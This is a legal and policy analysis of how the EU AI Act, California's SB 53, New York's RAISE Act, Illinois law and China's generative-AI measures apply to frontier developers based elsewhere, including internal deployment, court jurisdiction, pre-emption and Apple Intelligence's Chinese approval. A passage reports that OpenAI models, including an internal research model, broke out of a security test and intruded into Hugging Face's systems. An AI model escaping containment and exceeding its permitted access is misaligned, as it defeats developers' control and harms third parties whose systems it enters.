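The analogy has limits, some of which Pistillo points out. Scale is a doubtful test, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous yet plainly scientific. The GDPR's recitals define scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a new training method can be both a scientific result and the basis of a product. Researchers can lose the exceptions' protection by publishing. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who post their papers' code and models on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face may become liable under the Act.

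Article 2(8) excludes research and testing done before a model or system is marketed or put into service. A developer could read that exclusion as covering everything before public release, but Pistillo reads it as ending at first deployment, even if that deployment is inside the company.

In his reading, Article 2(8) keeps a model outside the Act while the company is training and testing it. Once staff in the EU begin to use a system built on the model, Article 2(1) brings the system under the Act, and Recital 97 brings in the model. Article 2(6) then exempts anything that the company built and uses purely for science. This reading reconciles the provisions, but it may be hard to tell when deployment begins, because companies often test a model by having their staff work with it.

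### Use in California and use in the EU

Practising lawyers have taken a narrower view. Weil says the Act "generally" does not apply to a model used only internally, subject to the two conditions in Recital 97. In Weil's examples, the Act does not cover a model that helps employees draft internal reports, but it does cover a financial company's model that only staff use if it shapes the investment advice they give to clients.

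If a model is used only in California and neither it nor its output reaches the EU, the model duties very probably don't apply on either view. Pistillo's first three arguments all depend on some use or supply in the EU. The fourth would become relevant if the output were sent to colleagues in Dublin, but it concerns the AI system rather than the model. Recital 97 treats the model as marketed only if the system is made available or put into service, so the developer would have a good case that it still need not evaluate the model. The developer's position is less safe if the model is essential to a service sold in Europe, for example if an internal model in California screens every European customer's requests for signs of misuse.

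Pistillo's and Weil's views lead to different results if staff in the EU use the model. In Pistillo's view, giving the Dublin engineers a coding agent puts the agent into service and places the underlying model on the market. A frontier model would then need a systemic-risk evaluation even if no customer used it. In Weil's view, the company has no duties for the model unless the engineers' work with the agent is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights.

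The dispute may depend on the meaning of "essential". A company could say that the coding agent merely speeds up work on its next product. That becomes harder to argue as the agent does more of the work, and Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that AI companies have already described AI as heavily involved in their research. The Commission could cite those statements against them. A cautious developer could avoid the problem by refusing its European staff access to unreleased models, but they would then have weaker tools than their colleagues in California.

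### The unreleased model in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal security test and into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Discussing the incident, Andrš concludes that the Act may apply to models that a company deploys internally and never releases, and that companies can't assume in-house models are out of scope.

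Whether the Act covers this model depends on what OpenAI was doing with it. If the company was only testing it, Article 2(8) would exclude it even on Pistillo's view. If staff in the EU were already using it as a working tool, Pistillo would count it as deployed. Article 2(6) would exclude it only if OpenAI had built and used it for science alone, even if the company called it a research model.

The Chinese commentary in Huxiu leaves more room for doubt than Andrš does. The Commission might be able to designate an unreleased model as having systemic risk, but the resulting duties fall on a provider, and a company that never marketed the model may not be one. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, is more definite. Bot Mutiny quotes Scannell's remarks to Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat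 an escape as putting an agent into service.

The Commission has not published a full answer. Its staff had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the guidelines. In October, an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official put the Hugging Face incident in that category. Hugging Face has operations around the world, and the intrusion affected customers in the EU.

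Under the official's view, a model that its developer keeps out of Europe could come under the Act even if nobody had supplied it there. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording, since a company whose model escapes hasn't supplied it to anyone. The view makes more sense as policy, because harm in Europe is a good reason for a European regulator to get involved.

OpenAI itself reported the incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act's reporting duty covered this incident but may not cover future ones. That is a practical problem for the wider reading, because the AI Office can't easily supervise an internal model it doesn't know exists. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino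 Lena, 2026).

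## How do California and New York law reach developers based elsewhere?

California's SB 53 bases a developer's duties on training a model, while the EU Act bases them on supplying the EU market. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. The definition doesn't mention where the model is trained, where the developer is based or where its customers are.

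A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from anywhere counts, so a company that earned $600 million in Asia and nothing in America would meet the threshold. CSIS treats the revenue figure as a condition of coverage, but the text also places some duties on smaller frontier developers. They must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that ignored its duties would break the law but not face those penalties.

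The rest of the statute doesn't limit its requirements to developers with a connection to California either. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that it has no specific language about a developer's activity in the state. Read literally, the statute would require a large London company that had never dealt with anyone in California to publish a safety framework.

A court would probably read SB 53 more narrowly. California's courts presume that a state statute does not apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied the state's overtime rules to visiting employees for the days they worked in California, but refused to apply its unfair competition law to their work elsewhere. Under that approach, SB 53 would cover a developer that trains its model in California or offers it to people there.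 It is less clear what else a court would count as conduct in California.

### New York's scope clause

New York's RAISE Act does have a territorial clause. Section 1424 of the original Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), limited the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 on the condition that it would later be amended, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. The amended Act keeps the clause word for word as section 1425 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, whereas the original would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law.

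The amendments narrowed the meaning of "deploy". In the December text, it included a developer's own use of a model, as well as making it "foreseeably available" to others. In the amended text from the New York State Senate, it means only making the model available to a third party. An unreleased model used by a developer's staff in a Manhattan office would probably still fall within the Act because of the word "operating", which is undefined.

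The duties changed much more. The December text prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A developer with doubts about a model would have had a reason to keep it out of New York. The amended Act drops the prohibition, relies on disclosure, and caps most penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also lets the responsible office within the state's Department of Financial Services consider adding reporting requirements.

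One new duty depends on what the developer does in New York, whereas the scope clause depends on where the model is. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company and its main owners, and paying a share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. If unrelated parties brought a model into New York, its developer might have to publish a safety framework but not file the statement.

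Illinois, the third state with a frontier law, uses nearly the same words. In an earlier, engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the phrase "in whole or in part in this State" appears in the filing rule but not in the sections on safety frameworks and incident reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless treats it as a condition for the whole Act, which seems the sensible reading. Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were at earlier stages when CSIS compared them in June 2026.

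### Three developers

Suppose that three companies have each trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and have revenue above $500 million.

| Developer | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco lab | Covered | Covered once New Yorkers can use the model |
| London lab selling an API to New Yorkers | Probably not covered unless it also serves Californians | Covered |
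| Chinese lab whose weights Californians download | Probably covered, but hard to enforce | Covered if someone in New York downloads or runs the weights |

The San Francisco lab couldn't escape SB 53 by refusing Californian customers, because it would still be developing the model in California. It would also have to move its work out of the state.

The London lab is making its model available to third parties in New York, which is how the Act defines deploying it. The size of its New York business doesn't matter. With $600 million in worldwide revenue and one customer in Buffalo, it would still be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework and file the ownership statement.

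The Chinese lab may not meet the two assumptions about compute and revenue. The three models above 10^26 FLOP on Epoch AI's list in May 2026 were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all American, though developers have released stronger models since. A large group such as Alibaba would easily exceed $500 million in revenue, but a start-up that gives its weights away might not, and would then face no civil penalty under SB 53.

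If the lab meets both thresholds, publishing the weights seems to be deployment, because both states' definitions include making a model available for copying. In California, the doubt is about where the deployment happened, since the lab uploaded the file in China and a Californian chose to download it. The state could argue that the lab was offering the model to Californians along with everyone else.

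If that argument failed, nobody in California would take over the lab's duties. Under the EU guidelines, a downstream firm can become the provider of a model whose developer has excluded the EU, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has used or intends to use. A Californian company that downloaded the weights and adjusted them slightly therefore wouldn't seem to qualify.

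### Whether a court has power over the developer

Even if a statute covers a developer, the state's attorney general has to sue to collect the main penalties, and the court must have personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, courts in a company's home state, usually where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, can hear any lawsuit against it. Courts in other states can hear a lawsuit only if the company deliberately directed some activity at the state and the lawsuit is related to that activity.

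The San Francisco lab is at home in California, and its sales to New Yorkers would normally let New York courts hear claims about the model it sells there. The same is true of the London lab if it signs up and bills customers in New York. Foreign companies have no general immunity from state courts.

The London lab would have a better defence if it sold only to a cloud company in Ohio, which then offered the model to New Yorkers. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English manufacturer sold metal-cutting machines through an Ohio distributor, and one of them injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over the manufacturer, which had aimed at the American market as a whole but not at New Jersey. The comparison is weaker if the lab runs its own API, because it would keep processing requests from New York, whereas the manufacturer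 had no further role after selling its machine.

Jurisdiction is most doubtful for the Chinese lab. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states let a Californian sue a Canadian e-commerce company in California over tracking software on his phone. The court allowed the suit even though the company had treated Californians no differently from anyone else. California's attorney general could cite the case, although a state court wouldn't have to follow it. The lab could answer that Shopify's software dealt directly with the man's phone, whereas the lab only put a file on another company's website. That defence would be much weaker if the lab also sold API access to Californians or had an office in Silicon Valley.

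A state that won in court might still not get paid. China's courts would be unlikely to help it collect, as with an EU fine, so the state would need to find money or property that the lab held in the United States.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The other constitutional limit, on what a state may regulate, bars states from discriminating against interstate trade or overburdening it. Courts infer this ban from Congress's power over commerce between the states, and apply it even where Congress has passed no law. Three Supreme Court cases matter most here.

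In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its melons in the state instead of at its existing plant nearby in California. The Court held that an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to the local benefits. Arizona lost because its interest in improving the reputation of its produce did not justify making the grower build a costly packing plant.

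In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that required brewers to promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighbouring states. The law effectively limited what a brewer could charge in Massachusetts. The Court said that a state may not directly control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders, and told judges to consider what would happen if many states adopted similar laws.

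For years, businesses cited *Healy* against any state law with large effects elsewhere. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows confined in cramped pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the law pressured farmers in places like Iowa to rebuild their barns. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with effects outside the state. The Court treated *Healy* as a case about price laws that favoured local interests.

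The justices split over the *Pike* balancing test. Five accepted that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. But one of those five, Amy Coney Barrett, agreed with two colleagues that judges cannot weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty, so the producers lost. Because six justices supported keeping the test in some form, a developer could still use it to challenge a frontier AI law.

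The best argument against SB 53 rests on its lack of a territorial clause. California's pork law applied only to meat sold in California, whereas SB 53, read literally, would regulate how a London or Seattle lab manages a model that no Californian can use. *Ross* doesn't clearly protect such a law, because the Court distinguished an older case in which Illinois had tried to regulate share sales between people with no connection to the state. New York's scope clause avoids most of this problem.

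A developer could also argue under *Pike* that it can't cheaply run a separate safety programme for each state. A pork producer can keep some of its pigs in larger pens for the Californian market, but a lab generally has one security system and one set of safety tests for a model. The strictest state would therefore in practice set the rules for the whole country. If all fifty states passed such laws, the lab might also face fifty filing systems and several different audits.

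In defence, the states can argue that their laws don't favour local companies. SB 53 most heavily burdens California's own labs, which can lobby and whose employees can vote there. The laws don't prohibit any sale and mostly require disclosure. Their benefits are also easier for a judge to recognise than the moral interest in *Ross*, because a cyberattack or biological weapon could kill Californians wherever the developer trained the model.

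The existing laws don't conflict, which helps the states considerably. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. A lab can meet the incident-reporting deadlines in all three frontier laws by reporting within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, instead of California's 15 days. The argument that these laws burden interstate commerce would be much stronger if one state required a lab to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

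New York's law looks fairly safe, and an attempt to strike down SB 53 as a whole would probably fail. Very few frontier labs have no staff, computers or customers in California. Such a lab would have a good case against having to comply, but a court could rule in its favor by reading the statute narrowly, without striking it down.

### Why developers don't leave out one state

Companies have withheld products from individual states. In 2018, Google excluded Illinois and Texas, which have laws on biometric data, from a feature that matched selfies to famous paintings. Meta switched off some camera effects in both states in 2022. So a developer could block users in New York from a chatbot.

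Keeping a whole frontier model out of New York would be much harder. IP addresses often indicate the wrong state, and people commute into New York from New Jersey and Connecticut. Many API customers are also national businesses. If a Texas bank built the model into software that its Manhattan branch used, the model would be operating partly in New York. To prevent that, the developer would have to prohibit use in New York in its contracts with customers across the country and check that they complied.

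Even if a developer could avoid these laws by withdrawing from California, New York and Illinois, it would gain little. About a fifth of Americans live in those states, and many of the developer's business customers have offices there. It would give up that market to avoid writing documents that it has probably written already. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before the law required it. The largest penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

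A foreign developer wanting to avoid these laws would therefore find it simpler to withhold its models from the whole United States. That would be a large sacrifice for the London lab. A Chinese lab that earned little in America might accept it, but it would have to stop publishing its weights, or at least try to stop Americans from downloading them.

Because developers release models nationwide, several law firms regard the state laws as national rules. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework".

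Someone in Ohio can read the framework a lab publishes for California, and Illinois's audit summaries will also be public. But incident reports go to the states that require them and are exempt from those states' public records laws. Ohio's government has no right to receive them and would have to rely on another state to pass on a warning. Only the attorney general of a state with such a law can sue a developer for the main civil penalties.

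Because the laws are similar, complying with more than one also takes little extra work. Latham & Watkins expects that developers already complying in California and New York will need only modest changes for Illinois until its audit requirement begins in 2028. That audit will probably affect a developer's practices everywhere, since a developer can't easily keep weaker internal controls for the rest of the country than for Illinois.

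### The federal attempt to displace state law

Congress can pre-empt, or override, most of these duties by passing a statute. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a larger bill but dropped the moratorium.

President Trump then tried to pressure the states without new legislation. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. It also gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of such laws. Colorado's was the only state law the order specifically criticised, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order could not repeal any state law, because a president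 needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to do that.

A president has somewhat more power where foreign relations are involved. In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. The Court found that the law interfered with the president's agreements with Germany and other countries. A foreign lab could cite that case if the United States made an agreement on AI testing with the lab's home country and a state's disclosure rules interfered with it. The lab could not make the same argument from the December order, which was a domestic policy.

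Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 over Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection but, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes, didn't raise the law's effects on other states. The case therefore did little to test the Commerce Clause argument against frontier laws. Jenner & Block adds that the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for the list.

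A magistrate judge soon paused enforcement of the Colorado law. Both sides had requested this because state legislators might replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The order was therefore not evidence that the law was unconstitutional.

California has done better so far in a case about disclosure. xAI asked a federal court to block a separate state law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data, and the court refused. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state was defending that decision on appeal in July 2026. The result could matter for SB 53 because both laws require developers to publish information, but it would not settle whether SB 53 reaches too far beyond the state.

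In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The ban would probably cover California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, although a state could argue that duties attached to a model's release target deployment rather than development. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

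A draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That blocking power could keep a model off the American market, which the state disclosure laws cannot do. The bill was still under negotiation in mid-September and was one of dozens of AI proposals in Congress, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

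The states have also prepared for federal rules that don't override theirs. California and New York may let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, though New York would still require copies of the reports. In Illinois, following a designated federal standard could satisfy the whole Act, but only if the standard included independent audits. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up only a voluntary review of new models, which is far less than Illinois would require.

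## How do Chinese rules treat foreign models, and why are Western ones absent from China?

The American state laws give a frontier developer little reason to leave the states that passed them, but the best-known American chatbots are absent from mainland China. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve users there, and the Chinese authorities block foreign services that don't meet their rules. Either decision could explain the absence by itself, so it is hard to say how much the rules contribute.

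### What the Interim Measures cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Article 2, in AGORA's translation (2023), applies them to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, regardless of the developer's nationality or where it trained the model. Companies, universities and other bodies are exempt if they research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

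If the retailer in Shanghai uses the San Francisco company's API to summarise contracts for its own staff, that looks like exempt internal use. The retailer has to comply with the Measures if it instead adds a shopping assistant to its app, because it is then serving the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) suggests that products for businesses, security tools and scientific research may also fall outside the Measures.

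It is less clear whether the San Francisco company would also have to comply. Article 22 counts a company as a provider if it supplies generative AI services "through programmable interfaces", which describes an API. The company could argue that it serves only the retailer, which serves the public. The Measures have no equivalent of the EU guidelines' rules for dividing duties between upstream and downstream actors.

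Article 17 limits the security assessment and filing to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", but that phrase could cover almost any public chatbot. Article 4 contains the content rules, which require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit material that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or promotes ethnic hatred, among other things. None of the articles mentions biological weapons or loss of control over AI, which are central to the American and European frontier rules. Chinese standards bodies published a framework in September 2025 that discusses those dangers, but following it is voluntary.

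Two other provisions would be awkward for an American company. Article 19 requires a provider to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. Article 14 requires a provider that finds users breaking the law to act against them, keep the records and report to the authorities. An American company that did so in a political case would face fierce criticism at home.

Under Article 20, if a service provided from abroad breaks Chinese law, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice means blocking it. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the final version added this article and dropped the draft's fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). A block works better than a fine because China can cut off a foreign website without the developer's cooperation.

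### The technical standard and the changes since 2025

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to carry out the security assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge filings.

The 2024 document set numerical tests, which the standard largely keeps. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to breaches of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It needs at least 500 more that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the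 model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

Because of that last test, a foreign developer cannot comply by making its model decline every question about Chinese politics. The model has to answer many of them in a way that Chinese reviewers accept.

The training data could be a bigger obstacle. Under the 2024 document, providers must sample each data source and exclude any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules. A Western developer has already trained its model on a large part of the public internet, including many foreign news sites that China blocks. It can add a filter to the finished model fairly easily, but it would have to retrain the model to remove a source from the training data.

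The law around the Measures has changed more than the Measures themselves. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, which Article 21 of the Measures refers to for penalties, took effect on 1 January 2026 and raised the maximum fines. They also let the government freeze the assets of foreign organisations whose activities seriously harm China's cybersecurity, a power that previously covered only attacks on critical infrastructure. The government seems unlikely to use this power against a company merely for running an unfiled chatbot.

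### What a foreign developer would have to do

To offer a chatbot lawfully to the Chinese public, the San Francisco company would have to take roughly these steps:

1. Set up a mainland company or find a Chinese partner. The application goes first to a provincial office of the CAC, so someone on the mainland has to make it.
2. Obtain a telecoms licence. A commercial online service generally needs a value-added telecoms licence, and foreign investors may usually own no more than half of a company that holds one. Since 2024 a pilot scheme in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen has lifted the limit for some services.
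3. Run the service from servers on the mainland and comply with Chinese rules on sending personal data abroad.
4. Adapt the model and test it against the standard.
5. File the results, together with the test questions, a list of blocked keywords and a description of the training data. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the CAC in Beijing. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials also questioned the models themselves, and that the process could take months.
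6. Label the output, monitor what users do, and update the filing when the service changes.

Article 23 of the Measures requires providers to obtain any permits needed under other laws and applies the general rules on foreign investment, without setting a separate ownership limit for AI. In the summer of 2023, shortly before the Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese app store and told their developers that such apps needed a licence.

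A developer could avoid much of this work by licensing its model to a Chinese company, which would then file and run it. Microsoft has long offered its cloud services in China through a local operator. But licensing a frontier model this way would probably mean putting a copy of the weights on the partner's servers. Developers guard their weights because anyone who copies them can run the model without permission.

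A Chinese business can add AI to an app much more simply by using a model that has already passed the filing process. It then usually needs only to register the app with its provincial regulator. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had accepted filings for 346 services, so businesses had plenty of domestic models to choose from.

### Whether any foreign model has passed

There is no public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has completed a filing for GPT, Claude or Gemini. Two foreign companies, Apple and Samsung, have completed filings for AI services on their phones. Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI were on a list of seven such services that the CAC published on 15 July 2026, and the other five came from Chinese manufacturers. According to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026), the seven were the first models designed for smartphones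 that the regulator had cleared.

Apple's filing may well cover a model that Apple developed. Its entry has a separate number from its Chinese partner's models, and BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* reported before the approval that the models running on the device would remain Apple's. But the CAC lists services without identifying the models behind them. Even if the model is Apple's, it has to be small enough to run on a phone, so the filing doesn't show whether the CAC would accept a foreign frontier model.

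### Apple Intelligence in mainland China

Apple Intelligence is a set of features for writing, photographs, translation and the Siri assistant. Outside mainland China, it has combined small models on the device with larger ones on Apple's servers, and has passed some requests to ChatGPT. Apple released the first features in October 2024, but not in mainland China, where it could not offer ChatGPT.

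Apple had begun looking for a local partner months earlier. Ke Yang (2026), in *苹果AI完成国内备案，千问、百度各有合作侧重*, traces the search from reported talks with the search company Baidu in March 2024. By June, Apple had reportedly also approached Alibaba and the start-up Baichuan. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple had chosen Alibaba. Baidu kept a role in search and in the Chinese version of Siri, according to Ke Yang's unnamed source.

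The approval took much longer. On 31 March 2026, the features appeared on some users' phones in China, but Apple quickly withdrew them. City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026) attributes the episode to a software glitch. Apple Intelligence passed the CAC's filing process on 8 July, according to Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026). The applicant was an Apple company in Shanghai. The filing number contains the digits 20250616. If those are the application date, the process took almost 13 months.

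After passing, Apple still had to adapt features that relied on Google's image search before it could launch, according to Wallstreetcn. It also needed permission from the industry ministry, which licenses phones for use on Chinese networks. In October the ministry's updated record for the iPhone Duo, a folding phone, listed three AI filings, one for Apple Intelligence and two for Alibaba's models. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Tim Cook, now Apple's executive chairman, announced the approval the next day.

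Apple scheduled a developer test version for 4 November, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Shanghai regulator has since extended the registration to tablets and laptops. On 2 December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reported that the first features would reach iPhone users later that month, more than two years after their American debut.

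The Chinese version uses Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, in place of ChatGPT. It sends requests that need a larger model to servers in China instead of Apple's private cloud. Phones sold on the mainland also download a "local security mechanism" that filters content, MacDailyNews reports, and they keep the Chinese version when their owners travel abroad.

The filter may work without sending every message to a Chinese company. TechNode found text in a test version of Apple's software saying that the phone would process requests itself, without sending them to Apple or to the local company that supplies the filter. Requests that users choose to send to Qwen in the cloud must be an exception. For the rest, Apple seems to have found a way to control content with less surveillance than a cloud service would need.

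The December release also leaves out Apple's rebuilt Siri and its image generator, Image Playground. Apple hasn't fully explained why. Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, notes that one of Apple's cloud models uses technology from Google's Gemini and that Apple might not be able to offer it in China, where a local cloud company would probably have to hold the data. If so, Chinese rules allowed Apple's smaller models but blocked the one that uses a frontier developer's technology.

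Apple had unusually strong reasons to persist. It sells tens of millions of phones a year in China, depends on Chinese factories and already stores its Chinese customers' iCloud data with a local company. A senior Chinese official told the *Financial Times* in November 2024 that foreign companies would face a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local ones. Apple worked with local companies and still waited two years. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business in China to protect, and using a Chinese company's model in place of their own would defeat the purpose of entering the market.

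### The developers' own restrictions

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT or its API in mainland China, but many Chinese programmers used the API through intermediaries or virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. In June 2024 OpenAI told some of them by email that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries and territories from 9 July. It said it was enforcing its existing policy and didn't explain why China was unsupported. Within days Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese developers were offering discounts or free use to the affected customers.

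Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use versions running in data centres outside China. This is strong evidence that neither Chinese nor American law prevented all business use in 2024. It also fits the exemption in Article 2, since a company using a model internally isn't serving the public.

On 5 September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, which include China. Its terms had already barred customers in those regions, but subsidiaries in other countries could still buy access. Under the new rule, a Singapore firm owned by a Shanghai group would lose access to Claude, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore.

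Anthropic's main reason was national security. It argued that Chinese law could force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that Claude might end up helping China's military. It also argued that such companies could compete with it by using Claude's output to train rival models, a technique known as distillation. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic evidently accepted that loss by choice, since no Chinese rule required it to turn away a firm in Singapore.

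These restrictions are hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. So a model not offered in China can still have Chinese users and influence Chinese models.

### Hong Kong and open weights

Hong Kong is part of China but has its own legal system and a largely open internet. The Interim Measures don't apply there, and it has no similar filing system for chatbots. Even so, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed Hong Kong as a supported location when they announced their restrictions, though both served Taiwan.

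Hong Kong is an imperfect comparison because Beijing imposed a national security law there in 2020, and the United States stopped treating the territory separately from the mainland for most export controls that year. A developer might also worry that people on the mainland would use Hong Kong accounts. But Microsoft has offered AI services based on OpenAI's models in Hong Kong, so local law evidently didn't prevent companies from doing so.

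Open-weight models are much easier to get on the mainland. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope host copies of many American models. The licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, has no territorial limits. Meta's licence for Llama 4 excludes companies based in the EU but not those based in China.

A Shanghai firm can experiment with Llama 4 or use it internally without filing. Offering it to the public is harder, because the firm would become the provider and have to complete the filing itself. The 2024 technical document also directed providers using someone else's foundation model to choose one that had already passed. These requirements make a Chinese model easier for most businesses to use.

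| Barrier | American chatbot on the mainland | American chatbot in Hong Kong | American open weights on the mainland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content rules and filing | Apply to any public service | Don't apply | Apply to whoever offers the model to the public |
| Network blocking | Cuts off most users | Nothing comparable | Blocks Hugging Face but not Chinese copies |
| Telecoms licence | Needed to operate locally | Mainland licence not needed | Needed by a company that sells a public service |
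| Developer's own restrictions | OpenAI and Anthropic refuse service | OpenAI and Anthropic refuse service | Few or none, depending on the licence |

### Which causes would be enough alone

If China stopped blocking foreign chatbots, OpenAI and Anthropic would still turn away people in Shanghai, as they do in Hong Kong. The developers might have chosen differently if the mainland had been open to them. OpenAI may have left China off its list partly because it expected a block, which is hard to rule out because it has not given its reasons. This is less likely for Anthropic, which gave security reasons and applied them to firms outside China.

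Network blocking alone would also keep a hosted chatbot from most of the public. If OpenAI opened its service to China without filing, the CAC could block it under Article 20. Some people would still get through with VPNs, as they do now, but few businesses would build a product on a connection that might fail.

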